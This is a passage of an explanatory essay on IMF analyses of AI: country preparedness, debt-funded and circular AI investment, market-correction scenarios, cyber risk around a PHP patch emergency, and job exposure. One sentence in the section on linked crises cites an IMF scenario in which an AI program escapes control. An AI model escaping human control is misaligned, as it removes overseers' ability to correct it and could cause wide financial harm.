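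In a more hopeful scenario, each emerging or low-income country becomes as well prepared for AI as the best performers in its own group. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because a government can train people and lay cables but cannot quickly shift its economy from farming to office work.

### How the IMF scores a country's preparedness

The AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries and has four parts:

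- digital infrastructure
- human capital and labor market policies
- innovation and economic integration
- regulation and ethics

For each part, IMF staff collect indicators from bodies such as the World Bank, the International Labour Organization and the World Economic Forum. Some are official statistics and others come from surveys of people's perceptions. They convert the indicators to a common scale, average them within each part, and then take the simple average of the four parts.

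The United States scores 0.77, China 0.64, and low-income countries 0.35 on average. In the IMF's *Managing Director GPA Press Briefing* (2025), Georgieva said that advanced economies, China and most of the Gulf states were in the top third, with low-income countries at the bottom. She called regulation and ethics the "trickiest" of the four parts.

China is well ahead of most emerging economies on the preparedness index, but its expected gain is only slightly larger than theirs because so many of its people work in factory jobs, which are rated as less exposed to AI.

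In a simple average, high scores on some parts of the index can offset a low score on another. A country that scores 0.2 on digital infrastructure and 0.6 on the other three parts gets 0.5 overall, the same as a country that scores 0.5 on all four. But good universities and sensible laws do little for AI adoption in a town without a reliable connection, so the first country's score probably overstates its readiness for AI. This is a concern for the poorest countries because they are furthest behind on infrastructure. Georgieva writes that advanced economies are three times better equipped on that part of the index.

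The index also has no separate component for access to advanced chips or models, so Cerutti and colleagues had to add it to their formula. The index ranks countries on conditions that staff believe will help, and some of those conditions are matters of opinion. Economists have begun to test its predictive power. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, uses the index to measure readiness in 56 economies and relates it to short-run growth in 16 industries.

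### Power, networks and rules

On the panel in Bangkok, Georgieva said people everywhere need access to digital infrastructure, access to electricity, and adequate regulation to benefit from AI. Electricity and digital infrastructure are more basic needs than regulation, which belongs with the safeguards she wants.

A country needs far less electricity to use AI than to host the data centers that run it. Georgieva cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centers will account for 3% of the world's electricity consumption by 2030, which is more than Japan uses today. But a health worker in a village needs only a charged phone and a signal, because the computing can happen on another continent. Many poor countries should therefore put ordinary electrification, which they needed anyway, ahead of a national AI data center.

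The two kinds of demand can still conflict, because data centers can drive up the price of power for other users. The IMF's January update said that the benefits of AI could spread across the economy if governments eased limits on power supply, expanded the supply of critical inputs and helped workers change jobs. Those conditions are hard to meet in a year when oil is scarce.

Countries also need money to build AI infrastructure. For Sub-Saharan Africa, Georgieva recommends a better business climate to attract private investment, along with targeted government subsidies and guarantees. Governments have to pay for subsidies immediately and for guarantees when projects fail. Many of these governments are already deep in debt, and those that most need the spending are often the least able to borrow for it. Lawder reports that the IMF sees more countries falling behind and becoming vulnerable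 to rising debt.

### Nagel's warning about global imbalances

Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, said on a different panel in Bangkok that AI could increase global imbalances. He said this was clear from the large investments it required in hardware and software.

Economists use "imbalances" to mean large, lasting gaps between what countries earn abroad and what they spend there. A country that invests more than it saves has to bring in capital from other countries to cover the difference, and it runs a deficit with them. The United States already ran such a deficit before the AI boom. If American companies now spend vast sums on data centers filled with imported chips, the deficit should widen, while the Asian economies that sell the chips build up surpluses. In January, IMF staff expected the technology boom to keep drawing capital into the United States,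 which supports his argument.

Cerutti and colleagues get the opposite result. In their model, AI makes American services such as health care and education much more productive, which lowers their prices relative to those abroad. The dollar weakens in real terms and American exports become more competitive. This effect on trade outweighs the effect of investment, so the US balance improves moderately.

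Timing may explain the disagreement. In the model, productivity starts to rise along with investment. In 2026, huge investment had come before the productivity gains, which fits Nagel's account. Whether the imbalance later shrinks depends on those gains arriving. If they don't, the countries that financed the boom will share in the losses.

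## The financial risks: a market fall and cyberattacks

Investors have already paid for much of the AI boom, but most of the productivity gains have yet to appear. Georgieva worries that AI won't earn enough, or soon enough, to justify what companies have spent. She also fears that attackers will use AI against banks and payment systems.

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026), which her staff published in Bangkok on the same day as the growth forecasts, singles out three possible triggers of market turmoil: a fall in AI-related assets, a jump in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. The staff chose these by how likely each was to cause a shock and how badly it could hurt markets, according to *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026), on the Chinese financial site JRJ.

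### Why the boom increasingly runs on debt

The biggest technology companies, known as hyperscalers, went into the boom with plenty of cash, but data centers are using it up, so they are borrowing. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that their free cash flow, the money a business has left after its running costs and investments, is falling fast.

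In her October post, Georgieva writes that hyperscalers' share of the money raised by issuing investment-grade bonds rose in two years from less than 1% to 10%. Rating agencies consider these bonds very likely to be repaid, and pension funds and insurers buy a lot of them. Her figure covers only new bonds, so hyperscalers' share of all the bonds that investors hold must be much smaller.

Debt changes who loses money if AI falls short of expectations. For example, a hypothetical data center might cost $10 billion and later turn out to be worth only $7 billion. If the owner paid in cash, the owner bears the whole $3 billion loss. If the owner put in $2 billion and borrowed the other $8 billion, the owner loses the full $2 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion, so part of the loss reaches the financial system.

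A hyperscaler with large profits from advertising or office software could repay its lenders even if a data center failed. Stan reports that "neoclouds", newer firms that mainly rent out computing power for AI, have more debt and lower profits than hyperscalers, which IMF staff think could make them weak links. There were signs of strain during the Bangkok meetings. Semiconductor shares and the bonds of providers such as the neocloud CoreWeave fell, and two Australian data center companies put off selling shares to the public, according to ifeng's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting.

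Future spending is expected to be much larger. In the same account, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centers and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of its output over that period.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a company invests in an AI developer that then buys the investor's products or computing power. Suppose a hyperscaler puts $10 billion into a developer, which spends $8 billion of it on the hyperscaler's computing power. The hyperscaler now has a stake worth $10 billion on paper and $8 billion in sales, and both companies look healthy. But the $8 billion was the hyperscaler's own money, so these figures don't show whether anyone else wants to pay for what the developer makes.

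If the developer's sales are then half what it expected, it cuts its next order for computing power from $8 billion to $4 billion, and investors halve their valuation of the company. The same shortfall costs the hyperscaler $4 billion in expected revenue and $5 billion on its stake. If the hyperscaler had also lent the developer money, it would have to worry that the loan might not be repaid.

The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", meaning that an investment loses value just as the income connected with it dries up. Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, told reporters in Bangkok that it was a "triple whammy", Stan reports.

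IMF staff looked at 14 such deals that companies had disclosed since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) counts about $300 billion of equity (ownership stakes) and $650 billion of debt in these deals. In return, the firms that got the money promised to buy $1.4 trillion of services and chips, at least $450 billion more than the financing. The developers will have to get the difference from paying customers or new investors, and only revenue from customers would show that the spending was worthwhile.

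Such deals are not wrong in themselves. Carmakers lend to their customers too, and a developer with a good model but no money needs some way to get computing power. If one developer fails, its supplier can rent the chips to another, but that works much less well if demand for AI falls everywhere at once. Telecommunications equipment makers faced this problem around 2000, after lending heavily to young phone and internet companies that bought their equipment. When many of those customers failed together, the manufacturers lost sales and loans at the same time and had few other buyers.

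The deals are also concentrated. Stan reports that a handful of companies hold most of the financing and promised revenue, and that the firms that received the investment carry about $320 billion of the debt. Trouble at one or two developers could therefore disrupt a large share of the deals.

Circular deals make it harder for outsiders to notice the trouble early. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warned that these deals make the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge, and noted that current share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". Someone who buys AI shares because sales are growing may be counting sales paid for partly with money the seller invested in the customer.

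### How a fall in AI shares could spread

A fall could begin with a developer announcing poor revenue, the first trigger Georgieva names. It could also begin in the bond market, without any bad news about AI. Much of the value of AI shares comes from profits that investors expect many years from now, and a higher interest rate makes those profits worth less today. At 5% a year, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth about $61 now. At 6% it is worth about $56, or 9% less. The same one-point rise takes less than 1% off the value of $100 due next year. Vamvakidis and Wu list this effect among the ways rising government bond yields could spread to other markets.

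Borrowed money then speeds up the fall. For example, a fund might own $100 of AI shares, half of them bought with a loan that its lender limits to half the shares' value. If the shares drop by 20%, the fund has $80 of shares against a $50 loan, so it has to sell $20 of shares and repay $20 to get back to half. The fund must do this whatever its managers think of AI, and its selling pushes the price down for other funds with similar loans. Stan reports that hedge funds' gross positions in shares, together with margin loans (loans for buying shares), now equal about 15% of the advanced economies' annual output.

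Neoclouds and developers that planned to replace old loans with new ones then find that nobody will lend to them on the old terms. Banks take losses on their existing loans, and so do private credit funds, which lend money from pension schemes and other large investors. Some of these funds have also promised to lend to companies on demand. In a crisis, many companies would ask for this money at once, just when the funds were short of cash. Vamvakidis and Wu think this would reduce credit for the companies that most need it, some of which presumably have nothing to do with AI.

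Banks may be less able to absorb such losses than they were a year ago. In the IMF's adverse stress scenario, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. Capital is the shareholders' money that takes the first losses. A bank below the requirement has not failed, but it usually lends less until it rebuilds its capital. The IMF judged banks resilient overall. Its scenario is a general downturn, so the 22% doesn't measure what an AI crash would do to banks.

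The losses would also cross borders. Ge (2026) reports in the Yicai article *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济* that the IMF compared stock markets by their beta to AI shares. Beta measures how strongly one price tends to move with another. A market with a beta of 1.5 typically falls by 15% when AI shares fall by 10%. Asia's advanced stock markets have high betas and might suffer the most, while the euro area, Britain and most emerging markets have lower ones.

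A country's low beta can understate its investors' exposure to a market fall, because it describes only the shares listed in that country, and investors there may also own shares listed elsewhere. From 2022 to 2026, foreign investors greatly increased their holdings of the American AI giants. A Dutch pension fund, for example, could lose heavily on its American shares on a day when the Amsterdam market hardly moved.

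Finally, the fall reaches the shops. People who own shares spend more when they feel richer and cut back when they feel poorer, which economists call a wealth effect. For example, a household with $100,000 in shares loses $30,000 when prices fall by 30%. If it trims its yearly spending by three cents for each dollar lost, it spends $900 less a year. That is tolerable for one household, but millions of households would be doing the same while hyperscalers cancelled building projects and orders for Asian chips dried up. (These figures are again invented.)

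Athanasios Vamvakidis, a deputy director in the IMF department that monitors financial markets, thought the first losses might stay within technology. He pointed out that investors had been distinguishing between sectors, and that shares outside AI had had a mixed year. Those shares had not all risen with the boom, so they have smaller gains to lose. He was most concerned about what would follow, because the economy's resilience now depends heavily on AI shares and AI investment.

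Governments also have less room to respond than in earlier crises because many are already deep in debt. Central banks would normally cut interest rates, but the oil shock is keeping inflation high, and Vamvakidis expected them to focus on controlling it unless the new shock was deflationary. An AI crash might well be deflationary, since it would reduce spending and so ease the pressure on prices. Central banks could then cut rates, though probably later than if inflation had been low to begin with.

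### What the IMF thinks a correction would cost

The October *World Economic Outlook* includes a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI, either because the technology falls short of expectations or because AI companies earn far less than hoped. In this scenario, investment in the United States falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. According to ifeng, the IMF stressed that this was not a forecast, and it didn't say how likely the scenario was.

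It set out two other scenarios. In the most hopeful, widespread use of AI raises productivity and brings strong growth with low inflation. In the other, AI works as promised but chip makers can't keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise for a while before productivity improves. Investors in data centers could therefore do poorly for a few years even if they are right about the technology.

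Published accounts disagree about how much the world economy would lose in the bad scenario, an unwinding of AI investment. Ge reports that world output would be up to 0.4 percentage points lower by 2028, investment up to 1.3 points lower, and consumption up to 0.6 points lower. According to ifeng, world growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 points lower.

These outcomes are very different. If the world economy would otherwise have stood at 100 in 2028, a loss of 0.4% leaves it at 99.6, which few people outside the industries involved would notice. If growth would otherwise have been 3%, a loss of 1.3 points leaves it at 1.7%, and world growth has rarely been below 2% in the past half-century.

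Both accounts use the number 1.3, but for different things, so it may be mislabeled in one of them. Ge's figures are at least roughly consistent with one another. Investment makes up about a quarter of world output, so a 1.3% fall in it directly removes only about 0.3% of output. The contents list of the IMF forecasts also includes a chart of how the scenarios affect the level of output, which fits Ge's description. Neither point is conclusive, and the larger figure could come from a harsher version of the scenario.

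In January the IMF estimated that a sharp reassessment of AI profits could trim growth by roughly 0.4 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. That estimate has since roughly tripled if ifeng is right, but if Ge is right it has hardly changed, even though companies have borrowed much more.

Either figure can be used to make the comparison that Georgieva left open on the panel. A one-time loss of 0.4% of output is slightly less than the half a percentage point she expects AI to add to growth every year. Even a loss of 1.3% would equal less than three years of those gains. If a correction only interrupted the boom, the loss would therefore be far smaller than a decade of gains. But if the correction came because AI couldn't deliver those gains, they wouldn't be there to offset the loss.

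These are also averages for the whole world, and the scenario depends on assumptions about how far panic spreads. Economic models are usually better at tracing how a fall in investment affects trade and spending than at predicting which lender will fail and who else will fail as a result. In her post, Georgieva describes a "severe scenario" in which losses cascade through the indebted and circular AI industry and then around the world, but she gives no figure for it.

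### Reasons not to be alarmed

By Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate of sales) by July 2026. Experienced forecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The 2025 fear that nobody would pay for AI proved wrong.

Whether $100 billion is enough depends on how fast it grows. To recover Van Nieuwerburgh's $10 trillion over ten years, before interest, running costs or profit, the owners of the data centers would need about $1 trillion a year, ten times what the two developers were taking in. The comparison is rough, because other companies also earn money from AI and some of the revenue has to pay for staff and research. Revenue that doubles every year grows tenfold in a little over three years, but at 30% a year it takes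 almost nine. The argument about a bubble is thus mostly about whether the recent pace of growth can continue for a few more years.

The companies at the center of the boom are also profitable. JRJ reports that IMF staff saw this as easing the pressure on share prices. It is an important difference from the internet boom of the 1990s, when many of the celebrated companies had never made a profit. But profits protect some of these firms less than others. A chip maker stays profitable only while other companies keep buying chips, and its current profits don't show whether those buyers will earn their money back.

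Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, said the hyperscalers had entered this cycle with a lot of cash, according to ifeng. Microsoft and Google are therefore unlikely to default because a few data centers disappoint. The cash is less help to the developers and neoclouds that depend on the hyperscalers, since the obvious way for a hyperscaler to protect its cash is to spend less on partners.

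In April 2026 IMF staff considered whether a long war in the Middle East could slow AI investment and so hurt companies that relied on circular financing. They wrote that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". That assessment covered only this scenario and only conditions at the time, though people sometimes read it as a verdict on an AI crash. By October the IMF had made an AI correction one of its three main risks and was warning about how quickly the debt had grown.

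Even then, they did not predict a crisis. They wrote that the three risks would not necessarily threaten stability on their own, but only if existing weaknesses in the financial system amplified them, according to Geng and Liu (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*. That seems about right for AI shares. Stock markets can fall a long way without a financial crisis, as they did after 2000, when investors had mostly bought internet shares with their own money. The borrowing is the main reason to worry more this time.

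Georgieva expects some turbulence whatever happens. According to ifeng, she said on the Friday of the meetings that people tend to overestimate a new technology's short-term gains and underestimate its long-term ones, and that current expectations were too high. If productivity doesn't jump immediately, disappointed investors may pull out, and the IMF would then have to deal with the problem. On this view, the market could crash even if AI eventually does everything its supporters hope, just as railway shares ruined many investors even though railways changed the world.

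### How a cyberattack could become a loss of confidence

The IMF was worried about cyberattacks before it worried about AI's part in them. The IMF (2024) found that no cyber incident had yet endangered the financial system as a whole, but that severe incidents had become more likely.

In April 2026, after an Anthropic model prompted concern about what AI could do for attackers, Georgieva warned that the global monetary system was not ready. The IMF published an analysis, *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*, on 7 May. In October, the IMF's Vamvakidis and Wu cited it when they called cyber disruption a growing source of systemic risk, and Georgieva cited it for her claim that frightening incidents involving frontier models could put financial stability at risk.

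The first, direct effect of a cyberattack might be to stop a bank's customers from paying bills or reaching their savings, or to stop traders from buying and selling. If the bank restores service within hours, most people will complain and move on. Banks have outages fairly often without any attack, and people don't regard those as financial crises.

The danger grows when people can't tell what has gone wrong. To customers, a bank whose computers are down looks much like one that has run out of money. They may also wonder whether the attackers have altered their balances, which is worse than a delay because it makes it uncertain who owns what. Each customer then has a reason to move money elsewhere as soon as the system comes back, in case others do so first.

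No bank can pay all its depositors at once. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100, keeps $15 in cash and has lent out the rest. It can meet withdrawals of up to $15 from its cash. If frightened customers ask for $20, it has to borrow in a hurry or sell loans at a loss, even though the loans were good. Other banks expecting payments from it may then hold back their own. This is what Georgieva means when she writes that an operational disruption could turn into "a broader confidence shock".

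Governments and central banks can interrupt this sequence. Deposit insurance promises customers their money back, up to a limit, and a central bank can lend cash to a sound bank that runs short. Both work well against rumors about bad loans but less well against a cyberattack, because insured customers still can't buy food with money they can't access, and emergency cash is of little use to a bank that can't send payments.

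An attack on one supplier could disrupt many banks at once. A country may have a hundred banks that all depend on the same cloud provider, payment network or piece of software. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that a major incident at any of these could spread through an increasingly interconnected system. Customers of a stricken bank can usually turn to another one, but not if it depends on the same supplier.

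### What AI changes for attackers and defenders

Software always contains mistakes, and some of them let intruders in. Once somebody finds such a flaw, the software's maker has to write a correction, called a patch, and thousands of organizations have to install it. Attackers try to use the flaw before the patch is installed. AI can speed up both the attacks and the writing of patches, but a bank still has to check that a patch won't break its systems, which can take days or weeks.

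According to Vamvakidis and Wu, in more than 70% of the cases reported so far in 2026, the maker had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it. They say this is more than double the share in 2021, when makers typically had close to 300 days.

That is a striking change, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it first seems. The figure covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, and most flaws are never used. It compares 2026 with 2021, before the current generation of AI existed, so other causes, such as a more professional criminal market for unknown flaws, could explain part of the rise. It also doesn't measure how much damage the attacks did. Whatever the cause, it shows fairly clearly that a bank can't count on a long warning.

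Defenders also have some advantages. A software company can use an AI model to check its own code for flaws before release, and a single patch protects every customer who installs it. Attackers need to find only one way in, but they cannot exploit a flaw that the company has already removed. In the long run, AI might therefore make software safer. The most dangerous period is probably the transition, while models are finding years of accumulated mistakes faster than organizations can install the patches.

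### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October, five days after Georgieva's panel, the maintainers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using models from OpenAI and Google. In this case, defenders using AI found the flaws before attackers did.

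Word of the flaws leaked early, though, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

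This is moderately good news about the risk Georgieva described. A flaw in software that runs much of the web became public in about the worst way possible while attackers had capable AI models, but the result in the first five days was far short of a disaster. The break-ins on the decoys show that the danger was real and that the fixes and precautions probably prevented a lot of harm.

But five days is a short time, and the lack of reports doesn't prove that nobody got in, since a careful intruder may wait months before doing anything noticeable. PHP was also a favorable case because researchers who wanted to fix the flaws found them before criminals did. If criminals had found them first, there might have been no patch to install.

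For finance, the precautions matter most. The BBC could limit access to its website for a while at the risk of annoying some readers. If a payment system did the same, it would cause the outage an attacker might want, and customers would have to trust its claim that it had shut down to protect them. Banks and payment networks therefore need ways to keep essential services running while they repair the rest, which is harder than switching everything off.

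### When one crisis sets off the other

The IMF lists a fall in AI shares and cyberattacks as separate risks, but either could make the other worse. ifeng reports that, in the IMF's bad scenario, investors might lose confidence in AI because a complex AI program escaped control or somebody used one in a devastating cyberattack. Governments might respond to such an attack by restricting the most capable models, which would reduce what developers could sell. AI companies' shares could then fall even if the companies had not yet lost any customers.

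A hypothetical example shows how much the connection matters. Suppose a severe cyberattack and a crash in AI shares each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both in the same year is 10% × 10%, or 1%. If a severe attack raises the chance of a crash to 50%, the chance of both is 10% × 50%, or 5%. Banks would then be five times as likely to face loan losses and a payments breakdown in the same year, and a bank that had prepared for each separately might not have enough cash or staff to deal with both.

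## The risk to jobs and wages

People would lose work if AI disappointed its investors and the market crashed, but they could also lose it if AI does everything its developers promise. When Georgieva talks about the second danger, she usually starts with the estimate that about 40% of jobs worldwide, and 60% in advanced economies, are exposed to AI.

### Where the 40% comes from

The estimate is almost three years old and comes from *Gen-AI*, an IMF staff note by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024). They used employment figures for 142 countries, sorted the workers into 72 groups of occupations, and scored each group's exposure with a 2021 index that compares AI with the abilities a job requires. Occupations above the median count as highly exposed, as in the growth estimates by Cerutti and colleagues. Roughly 40% of the world's workers hold such jobs.

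A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the scoring works. Suppose jobs use only three abilities, and AI's overlap with them is 0.9 for understanding text, 0.8 for reasoning and 0.1 for manual work. A judge's job is 50% text, 40% reasoning and 10% manual work, so it scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.78. An office clerk's job, at 60%, 20% and 20%, scores 0.72. A dishwasher's, at 10%, 10% and 80%, scores 0.25. If the median score is 0.5, the judge and the clerk are both highly exposed, the judge slightly more.

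Few people would expect judges to lose their jobs before clerks do, so Cazzaniga and colleagues add a second score, for complementarity, which depends on the social, ethical and physical setting of the work and on the skill it takes. Judges score high because society is unlikely to let software pass sentence unsupervised. AI may search the case law and summarize the evidence, but a person still has to decide, so AI will probably help judges get through more cases. Clerks score low because hardly anyone will insist that a human process an application form if software can do it correctly.

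| Share of employment | High exposure, high complementarity | High exposure, low complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 40% |
| Emerging economies | 16% | 24% | 60% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 74% |

About 33% of jobs in advanced economies are in the group where AI is more likely to replace people, a little over half of the 60% that Georgieva cites. The 33% is not a forecast of job losses, because the method doesn't account for what AI costs or how quickly firms adopt it, and it treats the tasks in each job as fixed.

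High complementarity doesn't guarantee that a job is safe either. If AI lets every lawyer handle twice as many cases, the profession keeps its size only if lower fees bring in twice as many clients. Cazzaniga and colleagues also warn that workers who can't use AI may lose out even in occupations where it mostly helps.

The 40% figure also doesn't measure how much more AI can do in 2026 than it could in 2021. The dividing line is the median occupation, so "high" exposure only means higher than in other occupations. If better models doubled every occupation's score, the median would double too, and the figure would still be 40%.

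Using a different method, the International Labour Organization counts 22.9% of workers in Southeast Asia as having some exposure to generative AI, and only 3.3% as working in the most exposed occupations (*Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN*, 2026).

Kurtenbach reports that on 12 October Georgieva described the 40% as jobs "either augmented or downgraded or eliminated". That fairly describes exposure, but she also called the 40% the impact "over time", which makes a figure based on today's occupations sound like a prediction.

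According to the note, earlier automation mainly threatened people on middle incomes, whereas the jobs that AI might replace are spread fairly evenly from the lowest earners to the highest. The jobs it is likely to assist are concentrated among the highest earners. Women are more likely than men to work in each kind of job, and graduates are more likely to than non-graduates.

### The study behind her remarks on the panel

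On Friday's panel, Georgieva described three trends that an IMF study had found, according to Kurtenbach. About 10% of jobs might be transformed or newly created, repetitive work would disappear, and people who benefited from the investment boom would generate new jobs in services. "The net impact is positive," she said, but "services don't pay a lot", so young people who would once have gone into routine professional work end up serving coffee.

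Kurtenbach doesn't name the study. The closest match is *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, a January staff note by Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026). They searched millions of online job advertisements in six countries for "new skills", meaning skills that employers hardly ever mentioned at the start of the 2010s. In advanced economies, about one advertisement in ten lists at least one new skill.

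That claim is smaller than the one in Kurtenbach's report. An advertisement for a dental hygienist counts if it mentions a recent screening device, although the job is neither new nor transformed. Many of the skills have nothing to do with AI, which appeared in almost 5% of American advertisements by 2025. In January, Georgieva (2026) correctly wrote "one in 10 job postings" in *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*. The error arose either on the panel or in Kurtenbach's paraphrase.

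Her claim that the net effect is positive is more problematic. Jaumotte and colleagues compared American local labor markets between 2013 and 2023. Where the share of job advertisements asking for new skills rose by one percentage point, employment rose by 1.3% and wages by 2.3%. To make sure this didn't just reflect booming areas asking for more new skills, they predicted each area's demand from its old mix of occupations and from what employers in California and Britain already wanted in 2013. The best-paid and worst-paid occupations gained, while those in the middle saw no clear gain. The worst-paid probably gained because people with higher incomes buy more services. So far, these findings fit her account.

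But these results cover all new skills. When the economists looked at AI skills alone, they found no gain in overall employment. In occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, employment after five years was 3.6% lower in regions with more demand for AI skills than in regions with less. If this is the study Georgieva meant, it supports a positive net effect for new skills in general but not for AI.

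Over the whole period, the spread of new skills predicted a 4.3% rise in an area's employment and a 5.3% rise in its population. Some of the extra workers presumably moved from other areas, so the national gain in employment may be smaller than the local gains added together.

The same estimate may explain Georgieva's statement in February, reported by South Asian Herald, that each person hired into an AI-related role leads to a net 1.3 jobs overall. The estimate was a 1.3% rise in employment per percentage point of advertisements, so deriving her figure from it requires treating advertisements as jobs and attributing the effect of all new skills to AI.

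The negative findings about AI skills also need a caveat, because the longest-run results concern an earlier kind of AI. The study was published in January 2026, so it can follow a region for five years only if the skills arrived there by early 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

### The Asia-Pacific study

More recent evidence comes from the IMF's October outlook for Asia and the Pacific. Lee (2026), in *IMF 아시아 AI 일자리 보고서* on the Korean site Prism Agenda, reports that IMF staff collected about 40 million online job advertisements from 19 economies, month by month up to April 2026. They compared occupations with high and low exposure to AI within the same country, industry and month, and allowed for how easily people could do each job from home.

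Until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, job advertisements for the two groups rose and fell almost together. During 2024 and 2025, advertisements for the exposed occupations fell nearly 10% behind. Divya Kirti, an IMF economist who presented the results in Bangkok, gave coding as an example of exposed work and managing supplier relationships as an example of the other kind, according to the Taiwanese news report *IMF談亞洲徵才* (Lin, 2026).

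Georgieva seems to contradict herself about whether AI is already affecting jobs. In her post of 15 October, she writes that there is "no apparent impact on the job market" so far, but also that employer demand has fallen by about 10% in highly exposed occupations. Three days earlier, she had said that "we are already seeing some of this impact" on jobs.

Her post leaves out that the 10% is relative to the less exposed group. Suppose employers advertised 100 jobs a month in each group before ChatGPT, and later advertise 110 in the less exposed group and 99 in the exposed group. The exposed group has fallen 10% behind, although its own advertisements are down by only 1%.

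Job advertisements measure hiring, which is a small part of employment. In an occupation with 1,000 workers, 100 might leave each year. If employers used to replace all of them but now hire 10% fewer people, or 90, the occupation has 990 workers after a year. That 1% drop would be hard to spot in national statistics. If hiring stays at 90 a year and a tenth of the workers keep leaving annually, about 960 remain after five years. IMF staff also expect the effect to build up slowly.

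Her statements can all be true if "no apparent impact on the job market" means no visible change in total employment. She should have written that, because the job market also includes hiring, which matters most to people looking for a first job.

IMF staff draw a fairly hopeful conclusion from the timing of the fall in hiring. They compared it with data from METR, a research organization that tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. The gap in hiring appeared when AI could manage tasks of roughly an hour, and it did not widen as AI progressed to tasks of a full day. If jobs disappeared in proportion to what AI can do, hiring should have fallen much further by then.

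This is the study's best evidence against an imminent collapse of office work, but I would not rely on it too heavily in forecasts. Firms take time to reorganize, so hiring in early 2026 may reflect the AI models of 2024. Hiring has also only stopped falling behind and has not caught up. The study misses most informal work, which employers rarely advertise online. Interest rates were also high in 2024 and 2025, and comparing jobs within an industry removes the effect of a slump in that industry, but not of a slump in which firms cut office staff first.

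### Young workers

A slowdown in hiring hurts people who don't yet have a job. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since ChatGPT's release. Jaumotte and colleagues note in their summary of the research that employment of more experienced people in the same occupations held steady or grew.

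The contrast between age groups makes AI a more convincing explanation, since a fall in demand for software, for example, should threaten programmers of every age. But it doesn't prove that AI is the cause, because a firm that is short of money often stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, which also hurts young workers first.

The pattern has also appeared elsewhere. According to Lee, South Korea's central bank found that workers aged 15 to 29 lost 211,000 jobs between July 2022 and July 2025, 98.6% of them in industries highly exposed to AI, while people in their fifties gained 209,000. But Korea also has fewer young people each year, and Korean experts dispute how much of the loss AI caused. Singapore's president said in October that AI was already reducing demand for entry-level graduate workers, according to Human Resources Director's *Get ready for an AI jobs tsunami* (2026). In South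 Asia, the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* identifies young, moderately educated workers in business services and information technology as the vulnerable group.

Beginners would plausibly suffer most, because junior analysts and programmers usually get well-defined tasks that someone else will check, and AI is good at those. Senior staff decide what needs doing and answer for the result. But an employer that stops training beginners may run short of experienced people ten years later. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because a rival can hire away anyone it trains.

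Other evidence points to little effect, or even a positive one. The ILO describes the disruption in Southeast Asia as "limited". Jaumotte and colleagues cite research by Aghion and others showing that French firms that adopted AI were more likely to expand their hiring. In Asia, IMF staff found that the roughly 6% of firms that ask for AI skills increased their hiring faster than other firms, even in occupations exposed to AI.

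Evidence from firms that adopt AI can be misleading, though, because it leaves out job losses at their competitors. Suppose two agencies each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 employees, while the other shrinks to 80. A study of adopters alone would suggest that AI creates jobs, but total employment at the two firms fell from 200 to 190.

The research as a whole makes it fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people for some kinds of office work, but it doesn't show a fall in total employment. Almost all the data are from 2025 or earlier, and the most recent are from April 2026, when AI agents were less capable than they were by the Bangkok meetings.

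The consequences may be worst in countries with young populations. Asia needs about 150 million new jobs over the next ten years, according to an October report by Bangkokbiznews. Factories there use more machinery and hire fewer people than they once did, and the office jobs that might replace factory work are the ones exposed to AI. IMF staff concluded that in countries such as India, Indonesia and the Philippines, future jobs are more exposed than existing ones. In the Philippines, about 70% of graduates already do work that doesn't require a degree, Lee reports. Aging countries could use AI to make up for a shrinking workforce if they handle the short-term disruption well.

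### Wages and labor's share of income

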